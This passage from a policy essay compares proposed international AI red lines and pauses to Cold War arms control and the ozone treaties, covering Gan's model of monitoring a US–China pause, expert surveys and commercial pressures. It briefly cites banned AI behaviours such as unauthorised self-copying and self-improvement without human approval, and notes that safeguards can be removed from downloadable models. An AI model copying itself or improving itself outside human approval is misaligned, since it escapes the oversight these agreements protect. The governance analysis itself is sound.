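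But both countries continue to install chips during the pause. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the pace of research every year. After two years the follower could catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The leader has less time to discover a breach and respond, so the two countries must spend more on monitoring to deter breaches. Gan calculates that both would still gain from the agreement as long as catching up takes at least 6.89 months, a limit they reach after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

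The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible and poses a problem for longer pauses. Gan applies it to a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause for five years from 2035. The model assumes that the two countries do not limit new chips, but doing so could slow the process. The ABM Treaty restricted mobile and space-based systems for a similar purpose.

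The earlier delays were mostly political, and governments could move quickly when they wanted to. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days in Moscow, using a draft from the year before. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to a faster phase-out of HCFCs within about a year of the assessment that suggested it. A serious accident might create similar urgency, and more than 70% of the specialists in Brandt and Segal's survey think such an accident is the most likely trigger for change in AI governance. A ban on a type of behaviour, such as unauthorised copying, does not become obsolete when models improve, although the tests for that behaviour might.

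Waiting for an accident is risky because a technology can become entrenched while governments are still talking, as missiles with multiple warheads did in the early 1970s.

### Commercial and military value

DuPont could support limits on CFCs because it expected to sell the substitutes for several times the price. AI has no obvious substitute. The companies building the most advanced systems want them to do as much useful work as possible, and governments want them for defence and intelligence. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by employees of these companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Axios quotes a US Treasury official making the same argument about China: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

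This objection is stronger for some red lines than for others. A company loses little if its model refuses to help make a biological weapon, because few legitimate customers need that help. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, then two months later released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions about biology and cybersecurity. A safer model like this is the closest thing AI has to a CFC substitute. It is imperfect because users can remove the safeguards from models they can download, and nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

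The red line on autonomous improvement would require much greater sacrifices. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, according to the statement their employees signed. Requiring human approval and assistance for each improvement could take away much of the commercial advantage they expect. The military value of automated AI research would make governments cautious too. Nixon gave up biological weapons when his advisers thought the United States hardly needed them, but he did not give up multiple-warhead missiles, in which the country was ahead.

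The number of developers could make AI arms control easier or harder. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they have a lot at stake, and the United States and China now dominate advanced AI. In Brandt and Segal's survey, 46% of respondents expected the ability to build frontier AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. If the majority is right, an agreement between two governments might work for a few years and then cover too little of the technology. The respondents still thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules.

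### Is nuclear arms control the right model?

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Matthijs Maas (2019) draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. First, norms that governments build into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon. Second, organised communities of experts can help to start arms control. Third, complex systems can fail in ways their operators do not foresee, so a promise of "meaningful human control" may not prevent a disaster. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons has the same weakness.

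Guest and colleagues cite Maas's second lesson as a reason to hold AI safety dialogues. The Cold War cases support a cautious version of that lesson. Experts helped shape several treaties, but they had the most effect where a powerful government already wanted one. Maas was also writing about military systems, which governments buy and control. The Beijing red lines apply to general-purpose models that private companies sell, so the ozone treaties may be a closer precedent for some of the red lines.

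An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says that getting companies and countries to slow down AI development could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. MacCarthy and Schonander worry instead that treating the US–China talks as arms control would spoil them. They would leave export controls and open models off the agenda, and they do not want the two governments to aim for a treaty or even shared norms. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which neither country waits for the other to act. Red lines might come later, after the two sides had built some trust.

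This approach has its own Cold War precedent. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking the Soviet Union to do the same, because he thought doing so was in the American interest anyway. Parallel action could work the same way to keep AI from helping terrorists, since each government has its own reasons to prevent that. It would be much less suitable for limits on self-improving systems. A country that held back alone might lose its lead, so it would want proof that its rival was holding back too. Each side would then need the reciprocal commitments and inspections that MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the talks.
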